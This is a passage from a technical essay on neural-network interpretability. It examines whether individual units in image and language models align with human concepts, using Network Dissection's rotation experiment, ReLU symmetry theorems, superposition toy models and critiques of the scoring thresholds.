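VA⁻¹(AWx + Ab) = V(Wx + b),

which is what it received before. The linear layer has absorbed the change of basis.

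These versions are all equally accurate, so training cannot select one for its accuracy. Plain gradient descent also favors none of them. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describe a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains it, and then reverses the rotation. With stochastic gradient descent, this produces the same network as training without the rotation.

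If the starting weights also favour no orientation, as with independent, normally distributed numbers, then every orientation of the trained layer is equally likely. Its unit axes are no different from randomly drawn axes, so a random rotation should leave the number of unique detectors unchanged on average. For training to align concepts with units, something must make some orientations more likely than others.

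### What a ReLU layer can absorb

With an activation function σ, the layer's output is σ(z). A change of basis A before the activation function is harmless only if some invertible matrix B has the same effect after it:

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

The next layer can then use VB⁻¹ in place of V. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al.) calls the set of all such matrices A the intertwiner group of the activation function σ. If σ leaves every value unchanged, the group contains all invertible matrices, as in the linear layer.

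A ReLU layer with two units is enough to show that a rotation can fail. The table shows two vectors under a 45-degree rotation, which turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71).

| Vector | ReLU only | Rotation, then ReLU | ReLU, then rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

For (1, −1), the order of the two steps changes the result, and using a different matrix B for the second step can't fix this. ReLU alone turns both (1, −1) and (1, 0) into (1, 0), so B would have to turn (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) in the first case and (0.71, 0.71) in the second. The rotated layer keeps the two vectors distinct, and no later step can recover that distinction once the original layer has merged them.

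Swapping the units and doubling one of them gives the same result before or after ReLU. If A turns (a, b) into (2b, a), then (1, −1) becomes (−2, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which A also turns into (0, 1). A swap works because ReLU applies the same function to every unit, and a positive rescaling works because multiplying a value by a positive number before ReLU multiplies the result by the same number. Reversing a unit's sign does not work, because it swaps the values that ReLU keeps with those it sets to zero.

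Godfrey and colleagues proved that nothing else works, for any number of units. Taking the derivative of both sides of the condition gives, for each pair of units i and j,

σ′(Σₖ aᵢₖzₖ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ).

The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones. Suppose row i of A has non-zero weights on two units, j and k. Changing zₖ alone can make the sum on the left go from negative to positive, which changes the left side. The right side depends only on zⱼ and stays the same, so the two sides cannot always be equal. Each row of A therefore has exactly one non-zero weight. Since A is invertible, these weights lie in different columns, and since sign reversals fail, they are all positive. A ReLU layer can absorb only permutations (reorderings of the units) and positive rescalings.

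The argument hardly depends on ReLU. Almost any non-linear function that acts on each unit separately restricts A to reorderings and rescalings, and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, allows only reorderings. But non-linearity alone does not impose this restriction. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) describes activation functions that satisfy σ(Qz) = Qσ(z) for every rotation Q, such as a function that changes only the length of the vector. A network with such a function is non-linear but has no preferred axes, so the paper treats the individual unit as an artefact of the chosen function.

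### Theorem 3.3

Theorem 3.3 of Godfrey and colleagues connects the group to the units. Call the half-line from the origin along a unit's positive axis that unit's ray. The theorem has two parts:

1. The intertwiner group of ReLU consists of exactly those invertible matrices that map the set of unit rays onto itself.
2. If every matrix in the group maps some finite set of rays onto itself, then each ray in that set lies along a unit axis, in the positive or negative direction.

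The second part follows from the rescalings, which turn any ray that is not on an axis into infinitely many others. For example, multiplying unit 1 by 2, by 3 and so on turns the ray through (1, 1) into the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1) and others. A finite set cannot contain them all, so the unit axes are the only finite set of axes that the symmetries of ReLU preserve.

Rescaling changes lengths, so the only rotations in the group are reorderings of the units, which a random draw will practically never produce.

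Theorem 3.3 is consistent with the proof that a rotated conv5 supports exactly the same outputs, because that proof concerns a rotation after the ReLU, which the next weighted sum can reverse. The theorem covers rotations before the ReLU, such as multiplying conv5's own weights by a random Q. The ReLU would then cut off different parts of the vectors, and no adjustment of the next layer's weights would restore the original network on every input. Godfrey and colleagues also measured how much such a rotation reduces accuracy.

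### Why separate units reduce interference

The symmetry result shows that the unit axes differ from other directions, but not that a network gains anything by placing features on them. *Toy Models of Superposition* supplies this part of the argument with a small network that compresses a list of features and then recovers it. The features occur independently of one another and are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, the network calculates

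h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x holds the features, h the units and x′ the recovered features. Column Wᵢ of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ.

Without any ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second measures interference, the error that arises when two features' directions overlap, so that one feature makes the other seem present. It is zero when all directions are at right angles to one another. Both sums depend only on lengths and angles, which rotations preserve. Interference in a linear layer therefore favors features at right angles to one another, but gives them no reason to align with the units.

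The hidden ReLU changes this. The next table compares two ways of storing two features in two units. Both use perpendicular directions, and b is zero for simplicity.

| Storage directions | Feature present | Units after ReLU | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | first | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | second | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | first | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 |
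| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | second | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the last row, ReLU removes the negative half of the second feature's direction. The network recovers that feature at half strength and wrongly outputs the first feature at half strength too. Giving each feature its own unit avoids both errors.

This holds for larger layers as well. A feature that occurs alone passes through ReLU unchanged only if its direction has no negative weights. Two such directions can be at right angles only if they share no units, because every shared unit adds a positive amount to their dot product. A layer with as many features as units can therefore store them all without error in this way only if each feature has exactly one unit.

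The incentive disappears if the network can operate where ReLU has no effect. When the researchers gave the hidden units a bias (a constant added before the activation function), training made all the biases positive, which kept the units above zero, where ReLU leaves values unchanged. The researchers therefore also set a task that requires ReLU, calculating the absolute value of each feature. With three features and six units, the trained network used one unit for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values, and added the two.

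### From marked axes to human concepts

The special-basis hypothesis combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The architecture marks the unit axes.
- Training places features on the marked axes.
- The features on those axes match concepts that people have words for.

Theorem 3.3 proves only that the architecture distinguishes the unit axes from other directions. Godfrey and colleagues cautiously asked whether the theorem could "potentially" justify interpreting single units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, likewise notes that features in a privileged basis "can but need not align with neurons".

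ReLU does not force features to align with units, because a bias can keep their values positive. ReLU would set the second value of the rotated lamp vector (3, −4) to zero. But if the layer first adds 10 to both units, the vector becomes (13, 6), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the 10. A ReLU layer can therefore carry features in any orientation as long as their values stay within a known range. However, the layer then acts as a linear one, so the network loses a non-linear step.

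Diagrams with two units can also make alignment look more automatic than it is. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) remarks that the intuition behind privileged bases "needs further explanation" and divides the space before ReLU into regions by the signs of the units. With two units there are four regions. ReLU leaves one unchanged, reduces one to zero, and flattens the other two onto a unit axis, so even random vectors often end up on an axis. The paper therefore hypothesizes that units that are often active alone are more interpretable. But with 256 units, each positive half the time and independently of the others, a typical vector has about 128 active units, and the chance that only one is active is practically zero. In a layer as large as conv5, ReLU by itself does not put vectors on the axes, so training would have to produce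 weights that do.

#### Evidence that training uses the axes

George Bird tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, using small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. He built activation functions that single out axes other than the units. The activations showed no pattern before training, but afterward they clustered around the chosen axes rather than the units. The layer he measured had no activation function directly before it, so the clustering must have come from changes in the weights. The clusters were strong around some of the chosen axes and almost absent around others.

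A test by Godfrey and colleagues also supports this view in convolutional networks. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of the units between the two halves. If each network had stored its features in its own random orientation, these changes could not have aligned them. The joined networks came within 10 percent of the originals' accuracy at all but one of the ReLU layers. An unrestricted linear map between the halves did better and nearly matched the originals, so the second network's units are not simply a reordered copy of the first's.

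More recent evidence comes from *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, in which de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They matched each unit of one model to the most similar unit of another, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but occurred in every pair. In a separate comparison of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, the drop averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end of training.

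The residual stream has no activation function that acts on each unit, so the ReLU argument does not directly explain this result. Training may instead favour the unit axes because of Adam, a training method that scales the update of each weight separately and so treats those axes differently from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributed a similar effect to Adam.

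The effect seems to be stronger in vision networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that the unit axes of vision networks also agree better across networks than rotated axes do, and come much closer to the best possible agreement.

#### Evidence about human concepts

Independently trained networks can develop the same units without those units being meaningful to people. De Varda and colleagues distinguish the claim that the same axes recur across networks from the claim that those axes match interpretable features. Researchers can test the first claim without a list of concepts. In principle, every network could develop a unit for the same mixture of properties, and training would then have used the unit axes without producing any unit that people could name.

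Mixed units do exist. Black and colleagues show one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. *Toy Models of Superposition* also allows for features that people do not understand. Its preferred definition of a feature is a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably reserve a unit. This definition, which the paper describes as slightly circular, makes alignment with units part of what "feature" means, so it would not help test whether Broden's concepts are aligned with units.

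de Varda and colleagues did test for human categories directly. They checked how well single units tracked grammatical correctness, word meaning and ratings such as how pleasant a word is. In all five groups of features, the original units did better on average than randomly rotated axes, by between 0.02 and 0.05 in correlation, though they did far worse than axes learned for the purpose.

Network Dissection also measures how well units match human concepts. The 80 percent drop is therefore more direct evidence about the outcome that the special-basis hypothesis predicts than about the cause of that outcome. Godfrey and colleagues later tested the role of the activation function by removing a ReLU from a ResNet-50.

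### The objection from superposition

Even if a network benefits from placing features on units, a layer may have too few units to give each feature its own. The network can then drop the less important features, or it can store more features than it has units, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this second option, called superposition, as a force that works against the privileged basis and pushes features away from single units.

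Overlapping features interfere with each other, but only rarely if they are sparse. If two features each appear independently in 1 percent of inputs, they appear together in only 1 of 10,000. Later units can also filter out weak interference. Black and colleagues give the example of one unit that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit that activates only when both are active can detect cars, even though neither of the two responds only to wheels.

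The balance between the two forces depends on how often features occur. In one experiment, the toy network with a hidden ReLU had ten features of decreasing importance and five units. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | Units with one feature | Units that share features |
|---|---|---|
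| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2, for three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, for five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, for six features |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5, for eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5, with a pair of units for each feature |

The architecture and the activation function are the same in every row. When features are common, the network stores the five most important ones on separate units and ignores the rest. It stores more features when they are rare, and no unit then has a single meaning. The absolute-value task, with 100 features and 40 units, gave a similar result. Each unit represented one feature when features were present in at least 30 percent of inputs, and all units were highly mixed at 0.1 percent. These are tiny networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers were unsure how much of the detailed structure carries over to real networks.

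If it does carry over, conv5 should have mixed units, because many visual concepts are rare and there are far more of them than units. Since Network Dissection keeps one label per unit, even perfect alignment could match at most 256 of Broden's 1,197 concepts.

A layer with superposition can still show a large drop under rotation. At intermediate sparsity, many units in the absolute-value networks had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Such a unit's highest values come almost entirely from its primary feature, while the secondary features produce lower values. Network Dissection keeps only the highest 0.5 percent of a unit's values, so it could count the unit as a detector of a single concept. A random rotation would spread the primary feature over all the axes, and the detector would probably be lost. The number of unique detectors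 could therefore fall by 80 percent even in a layer whose units are only partly aligned with its features.

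## The view that the scoring rule produces the drop

If a partly aligned layer can lose 80 percent of its unique detectors, the size of the drop depends on how Network Dissection counts detectors as well as on the layer. This suggests a third explanation of the experiment, which has a weak and a strong version.

According to the weak version of this view, rotated axes do match concepts less well than units, but the 80 percent figure depends on the activation threshold, the detection cut-off and the counting method. Other settings might have given 40 percent or 95 percent. According to the strong version, these settings create the drop, and a score without them would show that rotated axes match concepts as well as units do.

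Published criticism supports only the weak version. Zhou and colleagues themselves list several biases in the method. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the detection cut-off of 0.04 is surprisingly low and unexplained, but accepts that rotation lowers the alignment between units and concepts. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that Network Dissection overstates how selective units are, but they did not test rotated axes. None of them claims that the drop would disappear under another score, and nobody seems to have defended the strong version in print.

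The scoring rule cannot produce the drop alone, because Network Dissection scores units and rotated axes the same way. If a layer's units behaved just like randomly drawn axes, both sets would get the same count on average, whatever the settings. A drop therefore means that units differ from random axes in some way. The scoring rule alone also cannot explain why rotation causes no drop in some networks that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* scored with the same two thresholds. But the rule could still turn a slight difference between units and random axes into a large difference in their counts.

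### The detection cut-off

Suppose ten units each have an IoU of 0.05, and after rotation the ten best axes for the same concepts each have an IoU of 0.035. The scores fall by 30 percent, but the number of detectors falls from ten to zero. If the scores had instead fallen from 0.20 to 0.06, a drop of 70 percent, all ten axes would still count as detectors.

In a whole layer, the effect depends on how many units lie just above the cut-off. In a hypothetical layer of 256 units, the number of units above a given IoU halves with every additional 0.03. If rotation lowers every score by 60 percent, an axis passes a cut-off only if its score before rotation was at least 2.5 times that cut-off.

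| Detection cut-off | Detectors before | Detectors after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 161 | 81 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 102 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.06 | 64 | 8 | 88% |

The layer and the rotation are the same in each row. A reported fall of 75 percent would be correct, but it would depend as much on the cut-off of 0.04 as on the layer.

Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks is stable at other cut-offs, which partly answers this objection. The order is also stable in the table, where the rotated layer always has fewer detectors than the original. A stable order supports the claim that rotation lowers the count, but not the figure of 80 percent. However, Bau and colleagues' ranking compared different networks, and they published the rotation result only for the 0.04 cut-off.

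### The fixed size of the mask

The activation threshold gives every unit a mask that covers about 0.5 percent of all locations. This limits the IoU that even a perfect unit can reach.

The best possible mask lies entirely inside the concept's area, or covers all of it if the concept is smaller than the mask. The IoU is then the smaller area divided by the larger. Write p for the concept's share of all pixels. A concept smaller than the mask can reach the detection cut-off only if

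p / 0.005 ≥ 0.04, so p ≥ 0.0002,

and a concept larger than the mask only if

0.005 / p ≥ 0.04, so p ≤ 0.125.

A concept can therefore have a detector only if it covers between 0.02 and 12.5 percent of the pixels. Within this range, the accuracy needed to meet the cut-off varies widely.

| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
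|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The table bears on Freiesleben's complaint that even the best units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30 percent, which he takes to mean that the unit and the concept match only to 30 percent. But a low IoU can come from a small mask as well as from a poor match. For a concept that covers 5 percent of the pixels, a unit whose mask lies entirely within the concept scores only 0.10. His objection is stronger for rare concepts. A unit can count as a detector of something that covers 0.1 percent of the pixels even if 95 percent of its mask lies elsewhere. Few people would call such a unit a detector, even though its IoU is far above that of a randomly placed mask, which has an expected IoU below 0.005.

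The upper limit on the score is low for colours. Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9 percent of the pixels, and a perfect detector of it would score 0.055. No unit can count as a detector of a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels.

Zhou and colleagues tested how the mask size affects the labels of conv5's original units by varying the share of locations above the activation threshold from 0.25 to 4 percent. They found fewer objects when the masks were smaller than the standard 0.5 percent, and more units received labels for colours, textures and other generic concepts when the masks were larger. For example, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but the best label for both was "brown" when the threshold was loose. They prefer the tight threshold because it reveals what is specific about each unit.

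The limits derived above suggest a further reason for this pattern. With a mask of 4 percent, a unit can match concepts that cover from 0.16 to 100 percent of the pixels, so it could match any colour. The revised method of 2020 used a mask of 1 percent, which changes the range to 0.04 to 25 percent. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

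These limits are exact only when the mask covers 0.5 percent of the images being scored. Network Dissection scores each concept only on images with some label of the same category, and the mask may cover more or less than 0.5 percent of those images. Broden's 47 texture labels have 140 images each on average, so at most about 6,600 of its 63,305 images have a texture label. If a unit's whole mask lay in these images, it would cover nearly 5 percent of their pixels, and the upper limit would no longer apply. This exception does not arise for colours, because every image has colour labels.

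The mask has the same size for units and rotated axes, so it does not directly favour either. It could still contribute to the drop if rotated axes tend to respond to things that cover more of the image than units do. An axis that perfectly outlined a kind of region covering 15 percent of the pixels would score only 0.03 and would not be counted as interpretable. Testing different mask sizes could show whether this happens, but Zhou and colleagues report that test only for the original units.

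### Repeated concepts and missing words

A layer's score counts each concept once, no matter how many units match it. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units match "airplane" in ResNet, the network with the most detectors in the 2017 comparison.

Counting each concept only once exaggerates the drop if the remaining detectors are concentrated on a few concepts, but it can also understate the drop. Suppose a layer has 80 detectors, two for each of 40 concepts, and a random 16 of them survive a rotation. The number of detectors falls by 80 percent. About 14 concepts still have at least one detector, so the number of unique detectors falls by only about 64 percent.

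Zhou and colleagues warn that the unique count may favour large networks over small ones. That bias does not affect the rotation experiment, which compares 256 units with 256 axes.

Network Dissection can also miss units with a clear meaning because its list of concepts is fixed. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which Broden does not label. Other units may be too specific for the labels. If a unit detects only the legs of wooden stools, and these make up 3 percent of the pixels labelled "chair", then even a perfect mask of the legs has an IoU of 0.03 with "chair", and Network Dissection would record no detector.

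The choice of vocabulary can considerably change the number of units counted as interpretable. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) used a different method to label 64 units in a late layer. It confirmed 19 units with concepts from one image collection and 32 with concepts from another. The two tests also used different networks, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

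The vocabulary could produce a drop under rotation only if the rotated axes matched unlabelled concepts more often than the units do. This is possible, since people made the list without random mixtures in mind. A richer vocabulary might help to test it. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) mentions a method by Mu and Andreas that labels units with logical combinations such as "blue and not water". Such labels could describe an axis that responds to lamps or grass. But a typical rotated axis gives small weights to all 256 units, so a short combination of words is unlikely to describe it well.

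### What mixing does to a perfect detector

The criticisms so far concern how the score turns matches into a count. They don't show whether rotation weakens the matches themselves. A simple model can show whether it does in an ideal layer.

In a hypothetical layer, 256 units are active independently of one another. Each unit has the value 1 at the 1 percent of locations where its own concept appears and 0 elsewhere, and tiny random differences break ties between equal values. Each unit's mask covers 0.5 percent of all locations, all of them on the concept, so the IoU is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, the highest possible for a concept of this size.

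Now apply a full random rotation. The new weights are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/16. For any one concept, the largest positive weight that one of the 256 new axes gives to its unit is about 0.18. That axis is usually the best remaining detector of the concept, and its IoU follows in four steps:

1. At a typical location, two or three of the other 255 units are active. Their weights are positive or negative at random and add up to a background with a standard deviation of about 0.1.
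2. The highest 0.5 percent of the axis's values lie above about 0.30, which becomes the activation threshold.
3. Where the concept is present, it adds 0.18. The background must supply the remaining 0.12, which it does at about 10 percent of the concept's locations.
4. The mask and the concept therefore overlap at 0.1 percent of all locations, and the IoU is 0.1 / (1 + 0.5 − 0.1), or about 0.07.

The other four fifths of the mask lie where the concept is absent but several other units with positive weights happen to be active together. The result depends somewhat on how the background is distributed. If the background were normally distributed with the same spread, large values would be rarer and the IoU would be about 0.14.

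In this model, rotation reduces the match by a factor of about seven before any detection cut-off is applied. The axis still matches the concept better than chance, since a randomly placed mask would have an IoU of only 0.003, but it is a much worse detector than the unit was.

The cut-off then determines how many detectors remain. The best label of each rotated axis also has an IoU of about 0.07, varying somewhat because the largest weight differs from axis to axis. Axes often share a best label, so even with a very low cut-off the 256 axes would match only about 160 different concepts.

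| Detection cut-off | Unique detectors before | Unique detectors after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 256 | about 160 | 38% |
| 0.08 | 256 | about 70 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 256 | about 35 | 86% |

At the standard cut-off, the count falls much less than the IoU does. Nearly every axis still passes, and the count falls almost entirely because some axes share a label. The scoring rule can therefore understate the effect of rotation as well as exaggerate it.

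Real units start from much lower scores. The mountain, car and road units in the slides by Zhou and colleagues have IoU values of 0.11 to 0.15. If rotation also reduced these by a factor of seven, they would fall to about 0.02, well below the cut-off. This may be why conv5 lost more of its count than the ideal layer would, although conv5's units are not independent or binary, and several may share a concept.

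In the model, the original units have low activation at most locations and high activation at a few. A rotated axis combines many units, so the others obscure each one's activity. The drop in the score reflects this difference. Rotation would remove detectors in this way from any layer whose units are active rarely and separately, provided each unit matched a labelled concept. The model assumes this match, so it cannot explain where the match comes from.

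### The human check of the labels

A score with debatable settings could still give sensible results, and human ratings are some evidence that this one does. Raters approved 71 percent of its labels in conv5, compared with 91 percent of the human-written labels.

Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail than the first paper. Three people looked at each unit's top image regions, and each wrote a short phrase and stated how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three disagreed. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units with valid phrases went on to the comparison, where raters saw the human phrases and automatic labels in random order without knowing which was which.

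The results for conv5 differ by type of concept.

| Type of unit | Units | Approval of human phrases | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

Raters usually agreed with the labels for objects, the largest group, and slightly preferred the automatic labels for scenes. They rejected most of the texture labels. A drop would therefore mean less if it came mainly from lost texture detectors than if it came mainly from lost object detectors.

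The ratings show that the labels are not arbitrary, at least for objects and scenes, but the score could still be biased against rotated axes. To rule that out, raters would have to look at rotated axes for which Network Dissection found no concept and confirm that they see none either.

People's judgements also depend on what the researchers show them. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 artificial images, generated to activate one unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3 percent of conv5 units. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, counted 114 of 256 units as object units. The studies are hard to compare, because Gale and colleagues used artificial images, a stricter criterion and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

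### Other measures of the same units

Gale and colleagues also tested units as object detectors. A good detector should respond to most images of its object (a high hit rate) and to few other images (few false alarms). They recorded the responses of thousands of AlexNet units to 721,536 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly.

One unit in layer fc6 shows how much a unit's score can depend on the measure. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so its precision, a common measure, was 0.98. But the data contained 1,241 monarch images, and these 59 were only 5 percent of them. Seventy-two monarch images did not activate the unit at all. A lower activation threshold would include most of the monarch images, but nearly all the images above it would show something else.

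The last result partly reflects how rare the butterflies are. They make up 0.17 percent of the images, so even a small share of the other images will outnumber them. The unit still separates butterflies from other images far better than chance. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to be called an object detector is ultimately a matter of terminology.

To examine Network Dissection, Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest "bus" score in each of three more recent networks. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did. But for one unit, none of the 60 images that activated it most showed a bus, and none of the three units reached the precision of 0.75 that earlier work had required of an object detector. Gale and colleagues concluded that the Network Dissection label was unjustified.

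The measures may disagree partly because they test different things. Network Dissection checks whether the part of an image where a unit is active lies on a bus, whereas Gale and colleagues checked whether the whole image belonged to one of ImageNet's three bus classes. ImageNet gives each image a single class, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a false alarm even if the unit had located the bus correctly.

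These results make the interpretability measured before rotation look less impressive. If many of the original detectors are weak, the 80 percent drop is from loose matches to even looser ones. The results do not show that rotated axes would do as well as units on hit rates or false alarms.

### Scores without a detection cut-off

A direct test of the strong version would score units and rotated axes without a cut-off. *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) took a step in this direction by introducing the area under the inspectability curve, which combines the detector counts at all cut-offs instead of using the count at only one.

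Doumanoglou and colleagues adapted the idea to Network Dissection with two scores. The first, S¹, adds up the number of detectors over all cut-offs from 0 to 1:

S¹ = ∫₀¹ (number of axes with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ.

An axis with an IoU of 0.15 counts at every cut-off up to 0.15 and so adds 0.15 to the total. S¹ is therefore the sum of all the axes' IoU values. The second score, S², counts each concept only once at every cut-off, so it is the sum of the best IoU for each concept. The two scores can rank the same two bases in opposite order.

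For the ten units that fell from 0.05 to 0.035, S¹ would fall by 30 percent instead of 100. In the ideal layer of 256 units, S¹ would fall by about 85 percent and S² by slightly more. Without the detection cut-off, the drop is therefore no longer exaggerated in the first example, but it is still large in the second.

Doumanoglou and colleagues used these scores to compare the unit basis with learned bases. They relied on the 2017 experiment for the claim that random bases are less interpretable and did not score a random rotation themselves. Their scores still depend on an activation threshold, because computing an IoU requires a mask.

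Two standard measures also avoid the mask, because they use only the order of the values. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that an axis has a higher value at a random location with the concept than at a random location without it. Average precision ranks the locations from the highest value to the lowest. At each location with the concept, it takes the share of locations so far that have the concept, and it averages these shares.

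In the ideal layer, the two give very different impressions of the same rotation.

| Score | Original unit | Best rotated axis | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU with a 0.5% mask | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | about 0.11 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 1.00 | about 0.90 | 0.50 |

The rotated axis ranks a location with the concept above one without it nine times out of ten, so its AUC is still high. But locations without the concept are 99 times as common, and enough of them have high values to take up many of the top ranks. Average precision therefore falls slightly more steeply than IoU. The strong version of this view fails on both measures in this model, but reporting only the AUC could make the drop look minor.

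Researchers have applied such rankings to single axes. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) reports AUC values between 0.69 and 0.98 for three concepts in two layers when it averages each grid into one number. But training had tied those axes to the concepts, so they are not ordinary units. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* used the Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the same ranking as the AUC. Of its 32 confirmed units, 29 responded significantly more strongly to their concept than to other images. A significant difference can still leave many false alarms. One unit labelled "field" was active for 94 percent of field images but also for 75 percent of the others.

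No published study seems to have measured the AUC or average precision of randomly rotated units in an image network. The closest result comes from language models, where de Varda and colleagues (2026) found that units had a small advantage over randomly rotated axes. They used correlations, which need neither a mask nor a cut-off, so in those models, at least, the advantage appears even without thresholds. The advantage could be larger in conv5, which has a ReLU.

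*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared units with random directions in image networks without using concept labels. The researchers set one unit, or one axis of a randomly rotated layer, to zero and measured how the network's accuracy changed. Units were more specialised towards single classes than random directions, although the two differed only slightly in their effect on overall accuracy.

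## Whether training or the activation function makes units special

The AlexNets in the 2017 experiment were trained and had a ReLU, so the fall in unique detectors could depend on either or on the combination. Separating the two requires trained networks without the ReLU and untrained networks with it. Researchers have rotated and scored trained image networks without the ReLU, but the evidence about untrained image networks is indirect.

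### Removing the ReLU

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) contains the closest follow-up to the original experiment. Godfrey and colleagues used ResNet-50, a network built from residual blocks. At each image location, a block takes in a vector s, calculates a correction g(s) with three convolutions, and outputs

ReLU(s + g(s)).

The researchers trained a modified ResNet-50 without this last ReLU, so each block outputs s + g(s). They mention no change to the ReLUs inside g.

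The modified blocks can work in any orientation. Suppose a rotation Q turns s into Qs. If each block reverses the rotation in its first weighted sum and reapplies it in its last, the block outputs

Qs + Qg(QᵀQs) = Q(s + g(s)),

which is the old output, rotated. The blocks only need to share the same Q. In an ordinary ResNet-50 this fails, because ReLU(Qv) generally differs from Q ReLU(v). The output ReLU thus marks the unit axes of the ordinary network's block outputs, and removing it takes the mark away.

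The third network was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at the end of a block. All three networks classify ImageNet photographs. Godfrey and colleagues drew their rotations the same way as Bau and colleagues and used the same activation threshold and detection cut-off, but their main measure was the share of a layer's axes that detect any concept, not the number of unique detectors.

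| Network | Activation function on block outputs | Source of the weights | Share of detectors as the rotation grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | ready-made | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | none | trained for the experiment | stays level |
| ConvNeXt | none | ready-made | rises |

The fall in the ordinary ResNet-50 shows that the 2017 result was not unique to AlexNet and that rotation can reduce the number of detectors as well as the variety of concepts they match.

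Results from the other two networks are evidence against the strong claim that the scoring rule creates the drop. If the method penalised axes simply for being rotated, it would have lowered scores in those networks too, but in ConvNeXt the rotated axes scored higher than the units.

Training alone does not align concepts with units either. The modified ResNet-50 learned its task, classifying 76.1 percent of images correctly, about as many as an ordinary ResNet-50 usually does. But its units matched concepts no more often than randomly rotated axes did.

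The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves for 88 passes through the data but downloaded the ordinary one. The two may therefore differ in more than the ReLU. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained by the same recipe would have been a better control. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. Godfrey and colleagues also do not mention repeating the rotation in their description of the experiment, and no later study seems to have repeated the ReLU removal with Network Dissection.

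### The low starting counts

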